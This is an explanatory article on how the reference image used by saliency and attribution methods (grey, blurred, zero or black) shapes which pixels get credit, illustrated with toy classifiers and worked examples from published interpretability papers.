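# Reference images in saliency and relevance maps: what grey, blurred and zeroed baselines hide

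## Relevance maps, reference images and visual cues

A relevance map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is a grid of scores, one per pixel, that shows how much each part of a picture raised or lowered the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. People use these maps to find out what a classifier relies on, such as whether it labels a photograph "cow" because of the animal or the grass under it. Many methods for making the maps compare the picture with a reference image, often called the baseline, which stands for "nothing there". The reference can be a plain grey rectangle, a blurred copy of the original or an array of zeros. This choice affects which pixels can receive a score, so a reader who does not know the reference may mistake a blank patch in the map for something the classifier ignored.

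### What the classifier puts out

The classifiers in most of this work are convolutional neural networks, stacks of layers in which small learned filters pass over the output of the layer below. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical one on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, which makes 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes one raw score for every class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

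$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, $P_c$ is its probability, and the sum runs over all classes $k$. Exponentiating the scores makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The division also makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' scores. Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 4, "wolf" 2 and "fox" 0. The probability of "dog" is then about 0.87. If a change to the picture raises only the "wolf" score, to 4, the probability of "dog" falls to about 0.50, although the evidence for a dog is the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores because one can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' scores. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares maps of raw scores and of probabilities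 for a picture whose top three classes were all kinds of elephant. For similar classes like these, the raw-score maps look much alike from class to class, but the probability maps look rather different. In what follows, $f$ stands for whichever single number a method explains, and $f(x)$ for its value on the image $x$.

### What a relevance map shows

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many relevance maps fit the same prediction, because a map has as many unknowns as the image has input values, while the classifier supplies only one output. Every method therefore has to add its own conditions to pick one map.

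Papers also differ in how they define and display the scores. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) restricts them to the range from 0 to 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) also allows negative scores, for inputs that lowered the output. Since each pixel has three colour values, its three scores must be combined into one for display. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three by magnitude. The 2020 article adds the three together and displays the absolute value of the sum. A positive score in the red channel can therefore cancel a negative one in the blue, and the absolute value hides whether the pixel raised or lowered the output.

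A good map can still show where a network's mistake came from, without anyone inspecting the network's internals. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a network a photograph of several sheep, and it reported a cow as well as sheep. Their map for "sheep" covered the white animals, and their map for "cow" covered the one black sheep.

### Compared with what?

Saying that a pixel mattered means that the output would have been different without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make this point by describing how people assign blame: when they hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they have in mind what would have happened in its absence. But an image classifier requires a number in every position, so a pixel can only be "removed" by replacing its value with another. The new value is also a colour, and the classifier processes it like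 any other.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered a constant colour, random noise and blurring as stand-ins for deletion. They argued that what an explanation means depends largely on what the change to the input means. Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise this in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They list the mathematical choices behind the common methods, and next to "reference" they put the question "Compared to what?" They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a map should report the assumptions with it.

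There are two kinds of methods that rely on a reference image. The first replaces pixels and runs the classifier again. The second takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and reference images and divides it among the pixels.

### Replacing pixels and running the classifier again

Occlusion is the simplest version. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. Low probabilities mark the parts of the photograph that mattered. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the ball still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The pixel values placed in the covered region, here grey, are the fill.

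A sliding square hides one region at a time, and its size limits the detail. RISE, the method with which Petsiuk and colleagues made the sheep maps, hides many regions at once, at random. (The same paper introduced the deletion and insertion tests, which score a map by removing or restoring pixels in its order of importance.) The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
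2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. The result is a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask. Where the mask is 0 the pixel values become 0; in between, they are dimmer than before.
4. Run the classifier on the masked image and note the output for the class of interest.
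5. Repeat with thousands of masks and average them, giving each mask the weight of the output it produced.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They had two reasons for the coarse grid. Switching single pixels on and off can upset a network in ways that have little to do with the picture's content, and the number of possible pixel-by-pixel masks is astronomically large. In symbols, the score of a pixel $\lambda$ is

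$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \,\right]$$

where $M$ is the random mask, $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which restates many such methods in one notation, puts this in words: leaving aside the smoothing of the masks, the score is the mean prediction when the pixel is included. It follows that a pixel with no influence whatever does not get a score of zero. It gets the average output over all masks, and one has to read a RISE map by comparing its regions with each other.

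This procedure has an implicit reference image. It hides pixels by multiplying them by zero, so the reference is the fully masked image, an array of zeros.

### Gradients, and what they lose without a reference

One well-known kind of map needs no reference. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score, which is the rate at which the score changes when each input number changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives all these rates, so the map takes very little compute.

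A gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the image. Sundararajan and colleagues give a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no relevance, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, when a network's score for a photograph is already near its maximum, small changes to the pixels responsible for that score may barely affect it. Fong and Vedaldi also point out that if the classifier is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the same for every image and can hardly explain the output for any one of them.

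Occlusion can also miss saturated evidence. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. A classifier could respond the same way to a photograph of two dogs when a grey square covers one dog at a time. Random masking does better because it sometimes hides both. If each input is kept with probability one half, then for either input the average output over the masks that keep it is 1, compared with 0.75 for an input that has no effect.

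### Dividing an output difference among pixels

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, gets around saturation by starting from a reference image and adding up gradients on the way to the real one. The credit of input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the image and $x'$ the reference, both written as long lists of numbers; $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are their $i$-th entries, each one colour value of one pixel.
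- $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and marks the position on a straight path between them. At $\alpha = 0$ the classifier sees the reference, at $\alpha = 1$ the image, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ an even blend of the two.
- $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the gradient at that blend: how fast the output changes with the $i$-th number.
- The integral averages this gradient over the path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance that the $i$-th number travels. A number that is the same in both pictures travels no distance and receives no credit.

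In the earlier capped-sum example, suppose both inputs are 1 and the reference is two zeros. The two inputs rise together along the path. Each has a gradient of 1 for the first half, then the sum reaches the cap and both gradients drop to 0. Each input therefore has an average gradient of 0.5 and a credit of 0.5. The credits add up to 1, the difference between the output at the end of the path and at the start.

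That is no accident of the example. Sundararajan and colleagues prove, for practically any network in use, that

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

They call the property completeness. If a classifier gives an image 0.90 and the reference 0.05, the credits sum to 0.85. With a reference that it scores at 0.40, the credits for the same image would sum to only 0.50. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Usually 20 to 300 steps are enough to bring the total within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$, and comparing the two shows whether the steps were fine enough.

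Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the image is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole credit of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley–Shubik method, an older rule from economics, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

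"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also sets out what makes a reference suitable. The classifier's output on it should be near zero, so that the credits account for nearly all of $f(x)$. That condition is too weak on its own, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant", and the map would then contain traces of the altered photograph. The paper therefore also requires the reference to contain no signal at all, and it uses a black image for object recognition. However, a classifier may not treat black as an absence of signal.

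DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also explains the difference between the network's outputs for an image and a reference, and it needs only one backward pass. It runs both inputs through the network and records the activity of every unit. Then it works backward layer by layer, assigning each unit's change in activity to the changes in the units that feed it. Because it uses finite changes instead of gradients, a unit can still pass credit back where its gradient is zero. The contributions again add up to the output difference. Shrikumar and colleagues say the user must choose a reference that suits the problem, and suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. For handwritten digits they used an input of zeros, because the background is zero. An ordinary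 photograph has no such obvious background. Shrikumar and colleagues also note that multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular shortcut, amounts to using a reference of zeros, so a user can choose a reference without noticing.

### Grey, blurred and zeroed references

Three kinds of reference image are common for photographs. A grey reference has the same grey at every pixel and is one type of uniform reference, which can be any single colour. A blurred reference is a smoothed copy of the image, so it differs between photographs. A zero reference sets every input value to zero, and the colour this represents depends on how the classifier's designers rescaled the pixel values.

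### Places and cues

A cue is a property of a photograph, usually of some region in it, that a classifier can use. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Shape is the information in contours and spatial arrangement, from the outline of a whole object down to the form of its parts. Texture consists of repeated patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Colour is the chromatic information left after disregarding layout and texture. A greyscale print of an orange keeps the round outline and the pitted peel but loses the colour. Cutting the original photograph into tiles and shuffling them destroys the outline but preserves the colour and the texture of the peel.

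All three cues sit in the same pixels, and a relevance map has only one score for each pixel, so it shows which places were important but not which cue made them important. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network took the black sheep for a cow because black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. That is plausible, but their map shows only that the region mattered. A network that had reacted to the animal's outline, or to the look of its fleece, could have produced a very similar map. The separate scores for red, green and blue would not identify the cue either. The edge of a red object against a dark wall is a jump in the red values, so a large score in the red channel may come from the object's shape.

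## Why content shared with the reference gets no credit

In integrated gradients, each credit is an average gradient times the difference $x_i - x'_i$ between image and reference. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) call this difference the Delta in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. If the Delta is zero, so is the credit, however large the average gradient. A pixel whose red, green and blue values all match the reference therefore gets zero credit, even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

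Sarpong and Commey give an example in which the classifier multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the image is (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), each input gets a credit of 1/2. With a reference of (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. The output still depends on $x_1$, since setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The gradient for $x_1$ averages 1/2 along the path from (1, 0), but the formula multiplies that average by the difference in $x_1$ between the image and the reference, which is zero.

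Values that nearly match also get little credit. If the gradient for an input never exceeds some size $G$ along the path, the credit cannot exceed $G \times |x_i - x'_i|$. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that inputs at or near zero therefore do not show up on maps made with a zero reference. Changing the colour of a uniform reference moves the problem to the new colour, because the method is "blind to the color you use as a baseline", as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* puts it. In photographs, this can affect the object the classifier recognised, such as the black camera in an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

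### Occlusion follows the same rule

Occlusion involves no gradients, but it treats shared content in the same way. Sarpong and Commey write the score of a patch $p$ as

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x))$$

where $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ is the image with the fill in place of the patch. If the patch already has the colour of the fill, $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ is the same image as $x$. The classifier receives the same numbers twice and returns the same output twice, so the score is zero. This holds for any classifier that always gives the same output for the same input. A grey square placed over an equally grey stretch of road cannot reveal whether the classifier uses the road.

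In RISE, the random-masking method, a pixel whose input values are already zero stays the same whether a mask keeps it or hides it. RISE gives a pixel without influence a score equal to the average output over all masks. The zero pixel's score can differ from that average only because the masks tend to hide its neighbours along with it.

### Missing values and ordinary values

An input that equals its reference value gets no credit by design. Sarpong and Commey list this requirement among the axioms of attribution, under the name missingness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* defends it by arguing that nobody would want a method to highlight missing features as important.

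The same article gives an example where this goes wrong. A classifier predicts medical risk from a patient's measurements and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient arrives with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, and the doctor explains the prediction using a reference of zeros. Blood sugar gets no credit because the formula treats a reading equal to the reference as missing.

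Any reference made of ordinary input values has this ambiguity. Morasso and colleagues, who attribute the point to earlier work by Ancona and colleagues, explain that the value representing a missing feature must come from the input space, so an ordinary input can have that value too. Giving no credit where the input matches the reference is right if the feature is missing but can be wrong if it is present, and the input and reference values alone don't distinguish the two cases.

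### An example with two pixels

A toy classifier shows what this does to colour and texture. Its images have only two pixels, and each pixel has a colour strength $c$ and a brightness $l$, both between 0 and 1. The output is

$$f = (c_1 + c_2) + 3\,|l_1 - l_2|$$

The sum in brackets increases with colour strength. The other term increases with the difference in brightness between the two neighbouring pixels, which serves as texture in an image this small. The image has $c = (0.8, 0.8)$ and $l = (0.9, 0.3)$, so both pixels are strongly coloured and the second is much darker. The output is $1.6 + 3 \times 0.6 = 3.4$. Colour supplies 1.6 of this, or 47%, and texture supplies the other 1.8.

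The output rises by 1 for each unit of colour strength in either pixel. While the first pixel is brighter, the output also rises by 3 for each unit of $l_1$ and falls by 3 for each unit of $l_2$, because brightening the darker pixel reduces the contrast. All three references below have the same brightness in both pixels, so the first pixel is brighter everywhere on the path after the starting point. The average gradients are therefore 1 for each colour strength, 3 for $l_1$ and −3 for $l_2$, and only the distances are still needed.

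**Grey reference**, with $c = 0$ and $l = 0.5$ in both pixels:

- Colour gets $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ in each pixel.
- Brightness gets $(0.9 - 0.5) \times 3 = 1.2$ in the first pixel and $(0.3 - 0.5) \times (-3) = 0.6$ in the second.

**Zero reference**, with $c = 0$ and $l = 0$:

- Colour again gets 0.8 in each pixel.
- Brightness gets $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ in the first pixel and $0.3 \times (-3) = -0.9$ in the second.

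**Blurred reference**, in which each pixel takes the average of the two, so $c = 0.8$ and $l = 0.6$:

- Colour gets $(0.8 - 0.8) \times 1 = 0$ in each pixel.
- Brightness gets $(0.9 - 0.6) \times 3 = 0.9$ in the first pixel and $(0.3 - 0.6) \times (-3) = 0.9$ in the second.

| Reference | Output for the reference | Credit of pixel 1 (colour + brightness) | Credit of pixel 2 (colour + brightness) | Sum of credits |
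|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0.8 + 2.7 = 3.5 | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 3.4 |
| Blurred copy | 1.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1.8 |

The classifier and the image are the same in every row. With zeros as the reference, the dark pixel appears irrelevant, although it supplies half the colour and one side of the contrast. With the blurred copy as the reference, colour gets no credit.

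Occlusion gives similar results if each pixel in turn takes its value from the reference. The output falls by 2.0 and 1.4 with grey and by 0.9 and 0.9 with the blurred copy, as in the table. With zeros, it falls by 1.7 for the bright pixel and rises by 0.1 for the dark one. The 1.7 is lower than integrated gradients' 3.5 because blacking out the bright pixel still leaves a brightness difference of 0.3 in the other direction.

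### How the dark pixel loses its credit

The dark pixel's score of −0.1 is the sum of +0.8 for colour and −0.9 for brightness, but a map with one score per pixel shows only the total. The −0.9 is correct for a comparison with black, because raising the dark pixel from black to a brightness of 0.3 makes it more like its bright neighbour and lowers the output.

For any reference with no colour and a uniform brightness $b$, the brightness credits are $3(0.9 - b)$ for the first pixel and $3(b - 0.3)$ for the second. They add up to 1.8, the whole texture term, but the split depends on $b$. The dark pixel's credit is −0.9 at $b = 0$, zero at $b = 0.3$, because the pixel matches the reference, and 2.1 at $b = 1$. The bright pixel therefore gets the credit for the contrast when the reference is black, and the dark pixel gets it when the reference is white.

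Even a classifier with a fully known formula does not have a single correct map. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on models with known formulas, needs a reference even for its ground-truth scores, and uses zero unless it specifies another. The toy classifier's formula shows that texture contributes 1.8, but not how to divide that between the two pixels, since a contrast depends on both.

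### The credit left in the reference's output

Completeness also shows where the colour credit went in the blurred row. Rearranged, it reads

$$f(x) = f(x') + \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

The credits account only for the change in score from reference to image. The map leaves out the reference's own score, $f(x')$, which Sarpong and Commey call the offset. In the example, the blurred copy keeps all the colour and scores 1.6, which is the amount colour contributes to the image's score of 3.4.

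This can be proved for any classifier that is a sum of separate parts. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be linear, which means that the credits for a sum of two functions are the sums of their credits. If $f$ is a colour part $f_C$ plus a texture part $f_T$, completeness applies to each part separately, and the total credit that comes from colour is

$$f_C(x) - f_C(x')$$

A cue that contributes as much to the reference's output as to the image's therefore gets a total credit of zero.

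This can happen even when the image and the reference have no pixel value in common. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers a reference that sets every value as far as possible from the image's own, so that no distance is close to zero. For the two-pixel image, this reference is $c = (0, 0)$ and $l = (0, 1)$. It has even stronger contrast than the original, and the classifier scores it at 3.0. The texture credits then sum to $1.8 - 3.0 = -1.2$, so texture appears to be evidence against the class. The article rejects this reference because it contains a lot of information about the original image.

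Anyone who publishes a relevance map should therefore report $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ alongside it. Without them, a reader cannot tell that the map made with the blurred reference accounts for only 1.8 of the output of 3.4. If the software stretches the scores to fill the colour scale, a map that accounts for half the output looks as strong as one that accounts for all of it.

However, a low $f(x')$ does not show that the map is complete. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses the term "basic missingness" for a reference whose class score is close to zero. The grey and zero references both meet this condition, yet they give the dark pixel credit of 1.4 and −0.1, respectively. When a classifier combines inputs instead of adding them, the missing credit can go to another input. In Sarpong and Commey's product example, the reference (1, 0) moves credit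 from $x_1$ to $x_2$, even though its output is also 0.

The zero point of a raw class score is also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to the raw scores of all classes changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the gradients. If the toy classifier subtracted 1.6 from every output, the blurred copy would score 0 and pass the test for basic missingness, but colour would still get no credit. The grey reference would score −1.6, so the gap between the two references would still be 1.6. Because the constant doesn't change this gap, it helps to report the output for a second reference.

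Researchers disagree about what $f(x')$ should be. Morasso and colleagues want the reference to lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally. With two classes and probabilities as outputs, that means $f(x') = 0.5$, so the credits for an image scored at 0.9 add up to 0.4. This is a reasonable way to explain why the classifier scored one class above the other, but it leaves more than half of the 0.9 out of the map. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that different neutral references for the same network can still produce very different maps.

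*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) proposes expected gradients, which averages over many references drawn from the training data. A pixel then has zero distance only from the references that match it, which largely removes the blindness to one particular colour. Cues that many of the references share still lose credit. Averaging the grey and blurred rows of the table gives the pixels 1.45 and 1.15, a total of 2.6. The remaining 0.8 is the average output for the two references, which is half of what colour contributes.

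### Why the grey map cannot separate the cues

The grey reference shares neither cue with the image, and the credits measured against it add up to the full 3.4. But a reader who sees only the scores 2.0 and 1.4 cannot tell whether colour or texture produced them. A classifier that uses colour alone, $g = 2.5\,c_1 + 1.75\,c_2$, also has an output of 3.4 for this image and 0 for the grey reference. Its credits are $2.5 \times 0.8 = 2.0$ and $1.75 \times 0.8 = 1.4$, so its map is identical to the first classifier's.

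The ambiguity arises when the display adds up the scores stored for each pixel. In the toy example, keeping the scores separate would give 1.6 for colour and 1.8 for brightness. Separate channel scores would not help with a photograph, as with the red object against the dark wall. Separating the cues there requires a different experiment, such as comparing the classifier's outputs for four versions of the image.

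### What counts as a reference artefact

A reference artefact is a feature of a relevance map, such as a blank area, a strong score or a minus sign, that comes from the choice of reference and that someone mistakes for a fact about the classifier. A feature comes from the reference if an exact calculation with the same classifier, image and method but another plausible reference would remove or reverse it. It is an artefact only if the reader also draws a false conclusion from it. For example, when a map made with a blurred reference gives colour no relevance, a reader can correctly conclude that colour does not explain why the sharp image scores higher than the blurred one. The blank becomes an artefact if the reader concludes that the classifier ignores colour.

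Sarpong and Commey similarly count a map's dependence on the reference as a failure only if researchers leave the reference unnamed or present the map as canonical despite that dependence. Otherwise, they argue, the dependence is correct behaviour. Naming the reference is necessary, but a reader who does not know which cues it retains can still misread the map.

Taking too few steps along the path causes numerical error, which is a separate problem. Comparing the sum of the credits with $f(x) - f(x')$ reveals this error but not a reference artefact. The blurred credits in the table add up to 1.8, which matches $3.4 - 1.6$. Taking more steps would give the same zeros for colour.

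Noisy gradients can also make maps misleading. In deep networks, gradients can vary so rapidly with the input that they resemble white noise, an effect called shattering. The usual remedy, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over many copies of the image with a little random noise added. The toy classifier doesn't have this problem because its gradients are constant along each path, at 1, 1, 3 and −3. Its misleading zeros come from the distances, so smoothing the gradients doesn't remove them.

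A reference made of random noise can produce dark specks in the map that look like gradient noise. They appear where a random pixel happens to be close to the image's own value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes these specks as artefacts of the random draw. Drawing a new reference moves them, whereas noise in the network's gradients would persist.

Changing the reference is also a useful way to check interpretations of a map that seem convincing. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black reference to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The rims of the lesions got positive credit and the interiors negative, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. They may well be right, but the toy classifier, which responds to contrast, also gives negative brightness credit to the darker side of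 an edge when the reference is black, and positive credit when it is grey. Repeating the retina map with another reference would help show whether the negative interiors reflect the network's behaviour or the choice of black.

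## Zeros and black: dark regions and the meaning of zero

An array of zeros is the easiest reference to write in code, and papers often call it the black image. On raw pixel values the two are the same, because computers store black as zero in red, green and blue. But many classifiers never receive raw values. A preprocessing step first subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a typical spread:

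$$z = \frac{v - m}{s}$$

Here $v$ is the raw value on a scale from 0 to 1, $m$ is the channel's mean over the ImageNet photographs, and $s$ is its standard deviation. The usual means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the usual standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. After this step, zero represents the average colour, a slightly warm mid-grey.

| Colour | Raw values (red, green, blue) | Values after ImageNet rescaling |
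|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Mid-grey | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 | 0, 0, 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

In integrated gradients, a black pixel gets no credit against a black reference. Against rescaled zeros, its red value is 2.12 units below the reference, so an average gradient of −0.5 would give it a credit of 1.06. A pixel of exactly the average colour gets no credit against rescaled zeros but can get a lot against black. Zero is also ambiguous in RISE, which hides pixels by multiplying them by zero. The hidden areas turn black if the software applies the mask before rescaling and mid-grey if it does so afterwards.

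Papers do not always make clear whether a zero reference means black pixels or zeros in the normalised input. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* calls its zero reference a fully black image but describes its inputs as normalised. If the zeros were applied after normalisation, the reference was grey. The paper's maps mostly fail to highlight dark objects, which fits a black reference better than a grey one.

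Software defaults need the same check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *A-FMI* that the DeepLIFT code in SHAP, a library of explanation methods, uses a black image as its default reference. They applied it to pretrained Torchvision networks, which expect rescaled photographs. For these networks, "black" should mean the negative numbers in the table, and zeros produce grey. Converting the reference back into a picture with $v = m + s\,z$ shows which colour the software used.

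The ambiguity also means that a finding about how well zeros work holds only for the input scale used in the test. Morasso and colleagues cite a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which zeros gave poor maps, while the mean image and the channel means gave better ones. But if the inputs are rescaled by subtracting those channel means, the channel-mean image is itself an array of zeros.

### Two networks with identical outputs

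The number scale need not affect a map. Rescaling divides each distance between image and reference by $s$ and multiplies each gradient by $s$, so their product stays the same if the reference remains the same picture. Defining the reference as the number zero breaks this condition, because zero is a different picture on each scale.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they built a twin for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The twin needed no training. They copied all the weights and changed only the biases of the first layer, the constants that its units add to their weighted inputs. If $m$ is now the shift, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$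 gets the new bias $b - w \cdot m$, and the shift cancels:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

From there on, the two networks do the same calculations. They give the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%, and have the same gradients.

Plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks. Integrated gradients produced different maps with a zero reference, but identical maps with a black reference, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the smallest pixel value in the data.

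For example, a two-pixel classifier might output $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1 = 1$ is a white pixel in the pen stroke and $x_2 = 0$ is a black background pixel. The output is 2, and a zero reference gives the stroke pixel a credit of 2 and the background pixel 0. After the shift, the pixels are 0 and −1, and the new bias of 1 keeps the output at 2. Zero now represents white instead of black, so the stroke pixel equals the reference and gets a credit of 0, while the background pixel gets $(-1 - 0) \times (-1) = 1$.

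Kindermans and colleagues propose that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does, a requirement they call input invariance. The zero reference fails it. Still, each of the two maps is a correct comparison, one with a black page and the other with a white page. The error is to label both references "zero" and expect the maps to agree.

They also made the black reference fail, by adding a checkerboard pattern to every digit and adjusting the biases to cancel it. The black reference was a uniform image of the smallest pixel value, so the checkerboard remained in the difference between image and reference and appeared in the maps. Adding the pattern to the reference as well would have prevented this, since $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$. Some image pipelines subtract an average training picture pixel by pixel, which is a shift of the same kind. The safe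 procedure is to choose the reference as a picture and preprocess it exactly like the photograph.

Someone could exploit this weakness on purpose. Kindermans and colleagues took a hand-drawn cat, $\hat{s}$, and calculated the shift that would make the product of gradient and input equal to the drawing:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Integrated gradients then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, with both a black reference and a zero reference. The cat is easy to notice, but they warn that a similar distortion in a map of sound or text could be missed.

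### Zero references that nobody chose

Two other methods in the experiment, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, also gave different maps for the two networks, although neither asks its user for a reference. For gradient times input, the reason is a straight-line approximation. If the gradient at the image held all the way down to an input of zeros, the output would change by

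$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The terms on the right are the scores that the method reports, so the implied reference is $x' = 0$.

Gradient times input can be a poor approximation of integrated gradients with a zero reference. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit whose output stays at 0 until its input reaches 10, then rises by 1 for each additional unit of input. At an input of 11, the output and the gradient are both 1, so gradient times input gives a score of 11. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives 1, the actual change in output. Gradient times input therefore lacks completeness, the property that scores sum to the change in output. It also gives any zero-valued input a score of zero, as integrated gradients does with a zero reference.

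Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share $R$ among its inputs in proportion to weight times value:

$$R_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j w_j x_j}\, R$$

An input of zero receives no relevance, whatever its weight. Kindermans and colleagues classify this rule as a special case of deep Taylor decomposition, a related method that requires a reference for each unit. In this case the reference is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original relevance propagation rules give the same map as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, unless the software modifies them for numerical stability. This is not true of every version of relevance propagation, so users have to check which rule their software applies.

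Multiplying gradients by inputs implicitly uses an all-zero input as the reference, which is a mid-grey image on a network that expects ImageNet rescaling. Average-coloured pixels therefore score near zero, while black pixels can score highly because their input values are around −2. Someone who assumed that zero meant black would wrongly suspect the map of hiding dark regions.

One method in the experiment, PatternAttribution, gave the same map under all the shifts. It computes a reference for each unit from how the unit's inputs vary with its output across the data. Shifting the data also shifts these references, so the shift cancels.

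### What black hides

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the problem on photographs, using Inception V4, a network that classifies more than 80% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The network confidently recognises a killer whale, but the integrated gradients map does not highlight the animal's black parts. In an interactive figure, the reader can pick any colour in a photograph as the reference, and pixels of that colour disappear from the map even when they belong to the main object.

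The black parts of a real animal are seldom exactly zero in an image, so they still get a little credit. With the same average gradient, a patch with a raw brightness of 0.05 gets one nineteenth as much credit as a patch at 0.95. The whale's black skin would therefore look faint in such a map whether the network relied on it heavily or hardly at all.

The article also describes a version of MNIST in which the brightness of each image's top left corner encodes the label, with the digit $y$ given a brightness of $255 \times y / 9$. A network trained on these images classifies more than 99% of them correctly, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirms that it relies heavily on the patch. For the digit 0, the formula makes the corner black. A map with a black reference would give that corner no credit, although its blackness indicates that the digit is a 0. A white reference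 would likewise hide the white corner of every 9.

In medical images, dark regions can be evidence for a diagnosis. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) explained the predictions of networks that distinguish melanoma from two other kinds of skin lesion. They used random noise as the reference instead of black because black is strongly associated with melanoma. They argued that a black reference would give the lesion no importance.

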